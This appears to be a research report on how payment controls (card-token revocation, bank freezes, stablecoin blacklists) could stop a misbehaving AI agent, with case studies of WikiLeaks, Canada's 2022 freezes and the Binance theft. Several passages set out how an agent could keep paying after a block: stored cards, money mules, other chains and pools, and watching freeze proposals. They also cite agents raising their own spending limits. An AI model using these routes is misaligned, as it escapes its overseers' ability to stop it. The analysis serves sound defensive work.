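*Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes Mastercard's system for payments by AI agents. The company registers and verifies each agent before it can pay, then lets it use "agentic tokens", which carry data about the purchase the consumer wanted, including spending limits and how long the permission lasts. Sellers can recognise approved agents by a cryptographic signature, which the companies that deliver their web pages can check for them. At the checkout, the agent enters a temporary code from the token into the ordinary card fields.

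To register for agent tokens, the company behind an agent must give Visa its legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus a business identification number (such as a tax number) or proof of a relationship with a merchant's bank. It must also join a registry that lets Visa check its agents' signatures. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets sellers tell these agents from other bots. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a directory of verified agents and sellers, and a new signal for card issuers about how trustworthy a token's past use has been.

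Some companies connect many smaller agent businesses to Visa under one identifier. Blocking that identifier would stop all of those businesses' agents, much as blocking a wallet company's treasury would. Visa also requires each request to include an identifier for the smaller business, so it should be possible to block one business without blocking the others.

Several parties can revoke a token:

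- The card issuer can suspend a token, restore it or delete it. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* gives the example of a lost phone. The customer calls the bank, a member of staff looks up every token linked to the card, and then suspends the ones on that phone.
- Wallet companies and sellers can suspend or delete tokens they use, through separate Mastercard software. According to J.P. Morgan's *Token lifecycle*, sellers can't suspend Visa tokens, although they can delete them.
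- The network can demand deletion. The terms in Visa's *Token Management Service* allow Visa or another card network to ask a business to delete any token at the network's "sole discretion", and the business has to make reasonable efforts to comply.

Visa presents quick revocation as a main benefit of tokens for agents. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*, Visa describes tokens that each belong to a particular agent, have their own spending controls, and can be revoked instantly.

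Blocking an agent's payment token is close to an ideal control for an honest operator, because it is quick, affects only the agent, and can be undone by the operator. However, it only covers agents that use the token system. An agent with an ordinary card number can type it into a checkout page as a person would, and a fraudster has no reason to register an agent. Blocking the token also leaves the card number working, so if an agent has both, the operator has to block both.

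### Payments that still go through after a block

Freezing a card may not stop every payment. American Express' *Will recurring bills continue if my Card is frozen?* says that recurring bills will continue, and so will purchases from sellers that have stored the card and that the customer has used often before. Closing the account may not stop the charges either. A US government help page, *Why won't the bank stop accepting these charges?*, says that most credit card agreements require customers to cancel recurring charges with the seller before closing the account.

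This exception could matter for agents because cloud companies commonly store a customer's card and charge it monthly. The freeze might block an agent's new purchases but still let it pay the bill for its own server.

Replacing a card may not stop an agent's payments, because card networks run updater services that send the new card details to sellers that have stored the old ones. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* describes how a card issuer submits the new number and expiry date after replacing a lost, stolen or expired card, and sellers then request the update. In Which?'s *Beware the cancelled card loophole that can allow fraud to follow you*, Mastercard responds that the updates stop once the bank has marked a lost or stolen card as closed, and that cardholders can opt out. So the bank has to choose the right kind of block, and the operator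 should also cancel the agent's subscriptions.

Even deleting a token can fail if staff choose the wrong setting, because one option in Mastercard's software removes the token from the customer's device but leaves it active on the network. Marqeta's *October 2026 card network articles under development* lists a Mastercard change for handling payments made with tokens that customers have deleted from a device, which suggests that sellers do submit such payments.

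A card block might also fail during stand-in processing, when the issuer's systems are down and the card network approves or declines payments on its behalf. The Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* notes that these decisions take milliseconds and that issuers set their own rules for them. An issuer can give the network a list of blocked cards to decline, but a block that exists only in the issuer's own system, or a special rule for one agent, might not apply.

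Marqeta's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2026) records one such failure on August 26, 2026 at the company, which processes card payments for other businesses. For a time, the networks' stand-in systems handled some payments instead of Marqeta's real-time checks. An agent would have to be lucky to benefit from such an outage, so stand-in approval is a much smaller problem than stored cards.

Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines, a newer service for payments between machines, creates another kind of delay. A business approves a spending limit, and its agent then pays with digital vouchers. Sellers collect the vouchers and submit them later, and Mastercard guarantees settlement. If someone blocks the agent after a seller has collected a voucher but before the seller submits it, the agent has probably already received what it bought. Blocking the agent at that point can't undo the damage, although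 the spending limit caps it.

### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of secret US diplomatic cables. Within weeks, PayPal, Mastercard, Visa, Western Union and Bank of America had stopped handling its payments. No court had ordered them to stop. US politicians had criticised companies that worked with WikiLeaks, and the companies mostly cited their own terms of service. In January 2011, the US Treasury said it did not have the evidence to impose sanctions on WikiLeaks.

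The blockade of WikiLeaks was mainly a refusal of new payments rather than a freeze, although PayPal and a Swiss bank also blocked or closed accounts that held some money. In October 2011, WikiLeaks said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue, with monthly donations falling from more than €100,000 in 2010 to around €6,000 or €7,000. It said it had been living on its reserves for eleven months and would suspend publishing to concentrate on raising money.

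WikiLeaks survived the blockade. It published its files on prisoners at Guantanamo Bay during it, in April 2011, and began releasing new documents again that December. It also found other ways to take donations. Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, had asked WikiLeaks in December 2010 not to use the currency because it was too small to survive the attention. WikiLeaks waited until June 2011 to start accepting it. In 2012 a French non-profit began collecting card donations for WikiLeaks through France's national card system. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, claimed in 2017 that its bitcoin had returned more than 50,000%.

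DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, which processed Visa and Mastercard payments in Iceland, for cutting off its service. A Reykjavik court ruled in 2012 that Valitor had broken its contract and must reopen the service or pay a daily fine. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2013. In 2019 a Reykjavik court awarded DataCell and WikiLeaks' publishing company about 1.2 billion krónur (roughly $10 million) in damages.

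A handful of companies cut off almost all of WikiLeaks' income within weeks, and it kept operating at a lower level for years. This is good evidence that a payment freeze can slow its target down, but it might slow an AI agent less. WikiLeaks depended on thousands of donors who were used to paying by card, and most of them didn't switch to bitcoin. An agent that earns its own money may have only a few customers to persuade to pay another way. It also has no staff to pay, so its savings could last longer. WikiLeaks took six months to adopt bitcoin, which hardly anyone used at the time, whereas an agent could already have a stablecoin wallet before its bank account closed.

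### Canada's account freezes in 2022

In early 2022, truck drivers and other protesters against Covid-19 rules blocked streets in central Ottawa and several border crossings. On February 14, the Canadian government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since parliament passed it in 1988. The government then issued an economic order, which took effect the next day. According to *Emergency! The Federal Court of Appeal and the Emergencies Act Decision* (2026), the order required banks and other financial institutions to freeze the accounts of "designated persons", which in practice meant people taking part in the banned protests or supporting them.

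Banks did not need a court order for each account, and the emergency order protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The national police gave them names, and banks also had to check their own customers. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding around 8 million Canadian dollars, according to evidence at the later public inquiry. They began to lift the freezes on February 21, and the government ended the emergency on February 23. Most of the freezes therefore lasted about a week or less.

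It's hard to say how much the freezes achieved. Some protesters may have left because they feared losing access to their money, which was one of the government's aims. But police cleared central Ottawa by force between February 18 and 20, so the protest would probably have ended that weekend anyway. The order also covered cryptocurrency companies. Supporters had donated about 20 bitcoin, and organisers handed much of it directly to truck drivers.

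The legal challenge to the freezes lasted much longer than the freezes did. In January 2024, Federal Court Justice Richard Mosley ruled on four lawsuits and found that the government's use of the Emergencies Act was unreasonable. He also pointed out that freezing a joint account could leave relatives who had no part in the protest without money for household needs. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on January 16, 2026, according to *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* (Mach, 2026).

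The Federal Court of Appeal's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), states that the government acted beyond its legal authority and infringed Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) says the account freezes and the sharing of financial information breached the charter's protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that sued, argued that the police could have used existing laws to clear the blockades, according to National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach*. On the day of the ruling, Bronskill (2026) reported that the government had not said whether it would ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

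A government with emergency powers can evidently get banks to freeze hundreds of accounts within days if it knows who owns them. The first court ruling came almost two years later and the appeal ruling almost four, so the risk of losing in court didn't help the account holders in the meantime, though it could make banks and officials more careful next time. If a law for AI agents were written in advance, as Denton proposes, governments wouldn't have to stretch a general emergency power to cover them.

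### Known operators and borrowed names

Banks open accounts for people and companies, so a bank that freezes an agent's money is freezing its operator's. The freeze is more powerful if the bank knows who the operator is. The bank can then block every account the operator has with it, including ones the agent has never used, and investigators can search for accounts elsewhere under the same name. Most importantly, the operator has a strong reason to turn the agent off, because that may be the quickest way to get the accounts back. The freeze can therefore work even if the agent doesn't need money.

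A mistaken freeze can block payments that have nothing to do with the agent. If a company's purchasing agent starts behaving strangely and the bank freezes the company's main account, the company may be unable to pay its staff or suppliers. Banks might hesitate for that reason. If the agent had its own account or card token, banks could act sooner, because a mistaken freeze would do much less harm.

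The bank still has to know there is a problem. As Mills reported, some agents already use customers' bank accounts without the banks' agreement. An agent that logs in with its operator's password may look to the bank like an ordinary customer who pays a lot of bills. The bank will often learn about the agent only if the operator, a victim or the police report it.

Freezes are much weaker when the name on the account isn't the operator's. Some criminals open accounts with stolen or invented identities, and in November 2024 FinCEN warned banks about fraudsters who use AI-generated images or video (deepfakes) to get past identity checks. Others use money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. The EU's new name check doesn't catch either method, because it only compares the name a sender enters with the name on the account, so a payment made out to a mule by name passes.

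Some mules don't know they are moving stolen money. In March 2025, an older home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a fraudster, and the FBI's team had the account frozen. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The bank knew whose account it was, but freezing it put no pressure on the people behind the fraud.

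The freeze was still useful, because freezing a borrowed account can protect later victims even when the thief gets away. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank contacted the bank in Oregon, which found that the payment was fraudulent and recalled it.

An agent could obtain borrowed accounts much as fraudsters do. It could pay many people at once to open accounts, or trick them into passing money on. With each freeze, the agent would lose the balance of one account and have to find another person. If it kept only a few hundred dollars in each account, banks would have to find many accounts before it ran short of money. The account holders would lose access as soon as their accounts were frozen.

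## How stablecoin issuers block an address

A stablecoin issuer can freeze money knowing only the address that holds it, whereas a bank freezes an account that it opened for a named customer. The issuer can do this even under self-custody, where holders keep their own keys. A holder can sign a payment with the key alone, but the tokens are entries in a program that the issuer controls, and the program checks for blocked addresses before it moves them.

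### What the code checks

The USDT contract on Ethereum records whether Tether has blocked each address. BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide from a security company that sells address-screening software, reproduces the code for this. One function marks an address as blocked and publishes a notice on the blockchain, and another removes the mark. *Tether USDT smart contract* (2025), an overview of the code, shows that only the contract's owner can call either function. The owner is a Tether wallet whose transactions need more than one signature. Police and courts can ask or order Tether to block an address, but they can't do it themselves.

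When someone sends USDT, the contract checks whether Tether has blocked the sender's address and, if so, rejects the transfer. This check is in the token's transfer functions, according to an audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin. The contract doesn't check the recipient, so a blocked address can still receive USDT, which is then frozen too.

According to Circle's published design document for USDC, a blacklisted address can neither send nor receive the token. Only the "blacklister" role can add or remove addresses, and Circle controls who holds that role.

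This difference would matter for an agent that sells services. If Tether blocked its address, customers could keep paying into a wallet the agent couldn't spend from. If Circle did, customers' payments would fail, and the agent would have to give them a new address.

Paying through a facilitator doesn't get around the block, because the USDC contract checks for blocked addresses when the transfer runs. A payment the agent signed before the block therefore fails if the facilitator submits it afterwards.

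Circle can also pause the whole contract, which stops every USDC transfer on that blockchain. That would be far too disruptive a way to stop one agent, and the design document reserves it for a serious bug or a stolen key.

A block covers one token at one address. An agent whose USDC is blocked can still spend any USDT or ether it keeps at the same address. Each issuer makes its own list, and the lists may differ. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) found 449 addresses on Tether's Ethereum list and eight on Circle's, with no overlap. Both lists have since grown a great deal. They are public, so exchanges and payment companies can see that one issuer has blocked an address and refuse to deal with that address in any currency.

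### Destroying and reissuing tokens

Tether can also destroy the tokens at an address it has blocked, as BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) explains. Suppose a thief's blocked address holds 100,000 USDT. Tether calls a function that confirms the address is blocked, sets its balance to zero and subtracts 100,000 from the total supply. Tether can then create 100,000 new USDT in its own wallet and send them to the victim or a government agency, but the code doesn't require it to replace the tokens it destroys.

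In 2025 Tether destroyed $698 million of USDT and froze $1.26 billion. Some of the destroyed tokens came from earlier freezes, so the 55% ratio between these figures is not the share of that year's frozen tokens that Tether destroyed. The amount returned to victims can't be worked out from these figures either. *Stablecoin Giant Tether Reportedly Sought a 20% Cut to Return Stolen Crypto* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Tether has reissued $1.2 billion to date, including money for law enforcement.

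Circle's contract has no function for destroying frozen tokens. Its authorised minters, which create and destroy USDC, can destroy only tokens they hold. Frozen USDC therefore stays at the blocked address until Circle lifts the block, and then only someone with the key can move it. But Circle can upgrade the contract's code, so it could add such a function later.

Once an agent's tokens are frozen, destroying them would do little more to stop the agent. Destroying the tokens would remove the risk of someone lifting the freeze too early, but it would also give up the reversibility that Denton values.

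### Copies on other blockchains and shared pools

USDT and USDC exist on many blockchains, each with its own contract and list of blocked addresses, so a block on Tron has no effect on Ethereum. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Check if a USDC Address Is Blacklisted (2026)* gives the same warning about USDC. One key can control the same address on Ethereum, Base and similar blockchains, so an issuer has to block the address on each of them. Most x402 payments that researchers have studied took place on Base, where a block on Ethereum alone would have no effect.

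Some copies don't come from the issuer. A bridge is a service that typically locks tokens in a contract on one blockchain and creates matching tokens on another. BaseScan, a site for looking up transactions on the Base blockchain, lists a version of USDT that Base's creator bridged over under a separate contract. Tether's Ethereum blocklist doesn't apply to people who hold such a copy. Tether could block the address where the bridge keeps the original tokens, but then none of the bridge's users could get their USDT back.

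Issuers have built blocking into some of their own cross-chain systems. An audit by OpenZeppelin (2025) found that Tether's cross-chain token, USDT0, also stops blocked accounts from sending but not from receiving. Mintlify's *Denylistable Role* explains that version 2 of Circle's service for moving USDC between blockchains added a list of banned addresses.

A bridge's operators may be able to stop transfers too. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes how the board that governs the Gnosis bridge temporarily halted outflows of USDC and several other tokens in November 2025, after an attack on the trading protocol Balancer. The halt applied to everyone using the bridge.

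Shared pools cause a similar problem. A liquidity pool is a smart contract that holds many people's tokens so that others can trade against them. Once an agent has put USDT into a pool, the tokens are at the pool's address, so blocking the agent's address doesn't freeze them. The issuer would have to block the pool, which would freeze everyone else's USDT in it too. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that this gives criminals a reason to keep stolen USDT in pools. An issuer would have to decide whether stopping one agent was worth freezing thousands of other people's money.

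### Three levels at which a payment can stop

If an agent is about to spend $2 of USDC on an hour of computing, three kinds of company besides the seller might be able to stop the payment.

| Who | What they can do | How the agent might still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | Refuse to sign, cap spending, or limit which addresses the agent can pay | From a wallet with another provider, or with its own key |
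| Payment processor, such as an x402 facilitator | Screen the addresses and refuse to submit the payment | Through another processor, or by sending the tokens itself |
| Issuer | Block the agent's address in the token's code | From another address, or with another token |

The wallet provider has the finest control. Circle, for example, offers wallets for agents whose owners can cap spending per transaction, day, week or month, and list the addresses that the agent may or may not pay. These limits help guard against mistakes, but *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could sometimes get their own spending limits raised without a person's approval.

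A payment processor can act before the issuer does by refusing an address that is on no blacklist but has received money from a known scam. BlockSec recommends that companies handling payments in real time get screening results within five seconds. That is fast enough for most purchases but might be slow for an agent that buys data thousands of times an hour. Screening won't help if the agent's address is new and has no suspicious history.

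Only the issuer can stop an agent that has its own key and pays sellers directly, but the issuer also knows the least about the agent. A wallet provider usually has a customer's name and can see a run of unusual requests, and a processor sees which seller the agent is paying. Unless someone reports the agent, the issuer has only the public record of transfers.

Circle both provides wallets and issues stablecoins, so it could stop some agents by either suspending their wallets or blacklisting their addresses. Suspending a wallet affects one customer and is easy to undo, while a blacklisting is public and may alarm every company that deals with the address. If an agent uses a Circle wallet, suspending the wallet is therefore the better first step.

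### How much Tether and Circle have frozen

Tether has frozen far more than Circle. *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026), from AMLBot, a company that screens cryptocurrency for links to crime, gives totals for both issuers, and BlockSec has a later total for Tether.

| Issuer | Period | Addresses blocked | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 2023 to 2025 | 7,268 | $3.3 billion |
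| Circle | 2023 to 2025, or since launch | 372 | $109 million |
| Tether | Total at July 26, 2026 | 9,597 | $5.7 billion |

It is unclear what period Circle's total for frozen funds covers. Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* uses AMLBot's data and gives both companies' figures as covering 2023 to 2025, but AMLBot's own article describes Circle's as the total since USDC launched. If AMLBot's article is right, the gap between the companies in those years was even wider than thirtyfold. Tether's USDT is larger than Circle's USDC, but by a much smaller factor.

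Both companies froze much more in 2026. According to BlockSec data published by Bloomberg and cited by Torpey, stablecoin issuers froze about $9 billion between January and November 20, more than double the total for 2025. Tether froze over $7 billion of that. BlockSec's monthly reports add up to only $1.7 billion for Tether in the first half of the year, so either most of the freezes came after June or the two counts use different definitions. Circle froze about $1.1 billion, ten times its earlier total, after thieves robbed the exchange Binance in October.

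About two-thirds of the USDT in the July total was on Tron. Agents' visible payments look different, since nearly all the x402 money that Hodge examined was in USDC. So Tether's long record of freezes is good evidence of what an issuer can do, but for now Circle's decisions matter more for agents.

### When each issuer is willing to act

Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether considers it prudent, according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026). Tether often freezes tokens at the request of police, without a court order. Between 2023 and 2025, it coordinated more than 2,800 freezes with US law enforcement, or about 39% of the addresses it blocked, according to AMLBot.

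BlockSec believes that Tether's own monitoring for fraud and theft leads to more blocked addresses than government requests or sanctions do. This is an inference, because Tether doesn't publish a reason for each freeze. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) matched only 26 of the roughly 2,000 blocked USDT addresses in its Ethereum dataset to the US sanctions list, and another 121 to public court records.

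The reason for a freeze can be unclear to outsiders, even when the freeze is large. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million of USDT on Tron. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* links the wallets to Venezuela's state oil company, but BlockSec describes the same freeze as part of a US campaign against Iran.

Circle's stated policy is much narrower. In *When Open Systems Are Tested* (April 2026), the company said it uses its power to freeze "only when we are legally compelled by an appropriate authority". It argued that this limit protects holders from arbitrary or political interference. It also acknowledged that the law was too slow for the technology and asked for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that act quickly against crime.

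Circle was responding to criticism over that month's theft from the trading platform Drift. Unchained reported that Circle had let the thief move tens of millions of dollars of USDC through Circle's own cross-chain service for hours. In May, according to Torpey, Circle changed the wording on its website to accept a legal order from any government authority, where it had previously required one from a court. In October, it acted within about an hour of the Binance theft.

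A convincing report to Tether might be enough to get an agent's address blocked if it were running a scam in USDT. With USDC, someone would probably have to persuade an authority to order Circle to block the address first. Circle would find it even harder to act against an agent that was doing something dangerous but not clearly illegal. Tether's discretion makes it more useful in an emergency, but it also lets Tether cut off an operator's access to money without having to explain why.

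### How much money leaves before the block

Tether freezes an address in two steps, and the first is public. On Tron, one of the people who control Tether's wallet submits a request to block the address, and a second person confirms it, as BlockSec describes in its review of 2025. The address can still send USDT until the second person confirms the request.

AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025) used blockchain records and found that, since 2017, holders had moved $78.1 million out of targeted addresses before the freezes took effect. In one case, the delay between targeting an address and freezing it was 44 minutes.

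BlockSec later examined all 8,310 freeze proposals that Tether carried out on Ethereum and Tron up to February 2026. In 449 of them, or about 5%, holders moved money out during the gap, for a total of $215.5 million. The largest escape was $37.3 million in under four minutes. These holders made their first transfer a median of 77 minutes after the proposal, so many of the gaps must have been longer than 44 minutes.

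These studies show that holders moved money during the gap, but they don't establish why. Some may have been making a payment they had already planned. The fastest transfer came three seconds after the proposal, which suggests that software was watching for it or that the timing was a coincidence. An agent could also watch for proposals, day and night. Still, the amount moved during the gap was small compared with the billions Tether froze.

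Deciding to freeze an address usually takes much longer than the two signatures. BlockSec's *Following the Frozen* (2025) looked at 76 Tron addresses that Israel had named in public seizure orders. Tether had blocked 17 of them an average of 28 days before the orders appeared, and it blocked the rest an average of 2.1 days afterwards. During that delay, anyone reading the orders could see which addresses were at risk of being blocked.

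In the same study, 54% of blocked addresses had already sent out at least 90% of everything they had ever received, a figure that is widely quoted. The sample appears to be the 151 addresses that Tether blocked between June 13 and June 30, 2025. Nine in ten were on Tron, and one in ten was empty. Together the addresses had received $807.8 million and sent out $721.4 million, which left $86.3 million to freeze.

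These figures don't show that criminals get away with 90% of their money. They cover an address's whole life, and an honest shop that pays its suppliers would also have sent out most of what it had received. The totals also count some money more than once, because BlockSec found that 91 of the addresses had received money from other blocked addresses. Eighteen days is also a short period to generalise from.

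Bitquery compared addresses by how long they had been in use when Tether froze them. The table shows the share of incoming money that had left before the freeze.

| Time from first deposit to freeze | Ethereum | Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery blames delay for the money that left before a freeze, and quick freezes did catch a larger share. But it measures delay from when the address first receives money, which may be long before anyone misuses it. An address that has been busy for a year will have sent out most of its money whether or not Tether was slow. The pattern is consistent with speed mattering, but it doesn't show how much more money a faster freeze would catch.

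Most blocked addresses still hold funds when the freeze takes effect. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* found that 7.3% of blocked USDT addresses on Ethereum were empty at that point, and another 12.6% held less than $1,000. For USDC, the figures were 18.7% and 5.7%, based on only 123 addresses. An AI agent might need less than $1,000, so freezing even a small balance could matter.

None of these measurements separates money the holder has spent from money the holder has moved. A theft victim has lost the money either way, but the difference matters a lot to someone trying to stop an agent. If an agent has spent 90% of its income on servers, freezing the last 10% leaves it with nothing for next month's bill. If it has moved the 90% to another address instead, it still has most of its money after the freeze.

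### Mistaken and disputed freezes

On March 23, 2026, Circle blocked 16 Ethereum addresses at once. They belonged to businesses such as online casinos, currency brokers and payment processors. According to AMLBot, the businesses had no warning, and none was a sanctioned entity or known hacker. Circle was following an order in a New York civil lawsuit that the court had sealed, so the businesses couldn't find out what the case was about.

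One of the addresses was not a business wallet but a contract run by the DFINITY Foundation that connects Ethereum to another blockchain, the Internet Computer. Thousands of people used it, and none of them could withdraw USDC to Ethereum while the block was in place. AMLBot thinks someone used software to find addresses connected to the businesses in the lawsuit and no one checked what each address was for, but this is a guess because the case is sealed.

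Circle unblocked the first wallet, which held about $131,000, after three days. The other 15 addresses, including the DFINITY contract, were still blocked then. AMLBot notes that there was no established way to appeal. The businesses had to persuade Circle or wait for the court.

The mistakes in this case seem to have come with the court order, even though requiring one is supposed to prevent mistakes. The same thing could happen with agents. A wallet company's shared treasury would look closely connected on the blockchain to any agent that misbehaved, and an investigator's software could put the treasury on a list too.

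Critics also complain when no one steps in. In October 2026, some of the money stolen from Binance passed through THORChain, a protocol for swapping cryptocurrency between blockchains. Its team has often called it unstoppable, but Torpey reports that critics argued its operators were more able to intervene than that word suggests, especially since THORChain had halted trading in May after a theft of about $10 million.

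### Getting a freeze lifted

Tether rarely reverses a freeze. Of the 4,163 addresses it blocked in 2025, it had unblocked 150, or 3.6%, by the end of the year. It unblocked half of those within about 18 days. The eventual rate will be higher, because addresses blocked in December had little time to be unblocked. DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine* counted every freeze since November 2017 and found that Tether had lifted 7.5% of them, releasing 11.6% of the frozen money.

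These rates don't measure how often Tether makes mistakes. Most of the blocked addresses may well belong to criminals who would never ask for their money back. Some innocent owners may also have given up, or lost their tokens before they could prove their case.

*Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the British law firm EMM Legal, advises an innocent owner to first find out whether Tether acted on its own or at the request of an authority, and to save all records of the wallet. If Tether acted alone, the owner can send it evidence of who owns the money, where it came from and what it was for. If police asked for the freeze, the owner has to convince them as well.

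As a last resort, an owner can ask a court for an urgent order to stop Tether from destroying the tokens, or claim compensation afterwards. But Tether can act faster than any court, and since it moved its headquarters to El Salvador in 2025, most owners would have to sue a foreign company. In the United States, an owner can also contest government proceedings to take the money permanently by arguing that they did not know about the crime and could not reasonably have known.

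Victims of theft may face a fee to recover frozen funds. Hackers stole $50 million from the Singaporean exchange Bittok in 2020, and Tether froze some of the USDT. Torpey cites emails, seen by Bloomberg, in which a lawyer for Tether told Bittok's new owner of a 20% "reissuance fee" on any money it recovered. Six years after the theft, Bittok still hasn't received the money. People involved in other recoveries described the same kind of fee, and some victims got their money only in instalments.

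Tether's website lists a fee of up to 10%, or $1,000 if that is more, but only for people who sent tokens to the wrong place. Tether has not published a 20% fee as its policy. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, told Bloomberg that the company returns money in steps in case other people claim it, and that no law sets out how to do this.

All these routes assume that a person or company will claim the money. An operator whose agent was blocked by mistake could do that if it had kept records of what the agent bought and why. An agent that no one controls has no identity documents to send and can't easily hire a lawyer, so its money would probably stay frozen without anyone having to defend the freeze.

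## How fast freezes have worked against thieves

Large cryptocurrency thefts provide the best record of how freezes work against a fast, capable opponent. Thieves know that issuers may freeze what they take, so they start moving it at once. Blockchains record the time of each transfer and freeze. The results vary widely. Issuers and others stopped about 45% of the money stolen from the exchange Binance in October 2026, but only about 3% of what was stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

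### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* and the FBI both attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. North Korea denies it.

*How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises Binance's November 3 report on the theft. On October 20, the attackers used an employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to reach two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. Nine days later, they broke into the system that signs transfers. Binance's investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own, so the case is evidence about human thieves.

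Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives TRM Labs' times for the freezes. The times of the alarm and Binance's announcement come from Chowdhary, converted from New York time.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | 0 | The attackers start emptying Binance's wallets on ten blockchains |
| 20:24 | 19 | The main sweep, after which they have most of the money |
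| 20:38 | 33 | A security researcher contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | 56 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | 59 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | 70 | Binance says publicly that it is investigating a "potential security issue" |
| 22:01 | 116 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | 125 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
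| 00:08 | 243 | The Arbitrum blockchain's Security Council takes back about $30 million in ether and Arbitrum's own token |

Noticing the theft took longer than acting on it. Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, contacted Tether 33 minutes after the theft began, and Tether made its first freeze 23 minutes later. The attackers already had most of the money by the time Monahan contacted Tether, but they had left nearly $1 billion of USDT in one wallet, and it was still there when Tether acted. The first freezes by Tether and Circle came within three minutes of each other and together stopped about $1.8 billion.

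Weeks and Kharif (2026) report in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that Binance and the US government both asked for the freezes. Both companies therefore had more than one reason to act.

The Arbitrum council, a committee with emergency powers over that blockchain, moved the coins out of the attackers' wallet without their signature. This was closer to a seizure than a freeze. The council could do it only because those coins were on Arbitrum.

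### Why the published figures differ

Accounts of the response give different speeds mainly because they measure from different moments. Tether's first freeze came 56 minutes after the theft began, 37 minutes after the main sweep and 23 minutes after the alarm. Weeks and Kharif write that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes. They are probably counting from the first freeze or just before it, since Tether's chief executive announced the figure at about 21:25. The 56-minute figure is the right one to compare with an exit time, because the attackers could start moving the money as soon as they had it.

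Estimates of the amount stolen differ partly because prices moved. TRM Labs valued the stolen assets at $6.36 billion at the time of the theft and $6.23 billion when it reported, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Binance put the figure at $6.34 billion on November 3.

The frozen amounts were counted at different times. Binance counted $2.54 billion at 23:35 UTC on the night of the theft, and TRM Labs counted $2.7 billion 55 minutes later. Binance reported about $3 billion the next day. On November 3, it reported $2.85 billion "frozen or intercepted", which is 45% of its estimate of the theft. Circle's total grew from about $825 million on the first night to the $1.1 billion that Weeks and Kharif report.

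Sources differ on who deserves credit for the freezes. Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, attributes more than $2.7 billion in freezes to federal authorities. This is probably mostly the same money that TRM Labs counted, because the authorities asked for freezes that the issuers then carried out. The individual freezes in TRM Labs' count, including about 1.77 billion USDT, add up to almost exactly $2.7 billion.

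### What the attackers kept

According to TRM Labs, the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. They had also taken about $296 million of XRP in the first four minutes. Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, could freeze only its dollar token. EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) cites a higher estimate from Elliptic, another blockchain analytics firm, that the attackers controlled about $3.28 billion. Elliptic's figure probably also includes XRP and other tokens.

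Some of the stablecoins escaped too. Novaknown describes four routes:

- The attackers sold about 325 million USDT for ether.
- They deposited 60 million USDT with Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, and borrowed 19,760 ether against it. They could keep the ether and never repay the loan.
- They put 300 million USDT into JustLend, a similar service on Tron, where it would be mixed with other people's money.
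- They sold 48 million RLUSD before Ripple's freeze.

The attackers lost about 12% of the USDT they converted to ether, because they paid roughly $2,650 for each ether when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. Bitquery estimated that bad prices cost them about $119 million in all. They had too much USDT to sell at once, so buyers could demand a discount.

These amounts make it possible to separate two reasons why money escaped:

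share frozen = share held in freezable tokens × share of those tokens frozen in time

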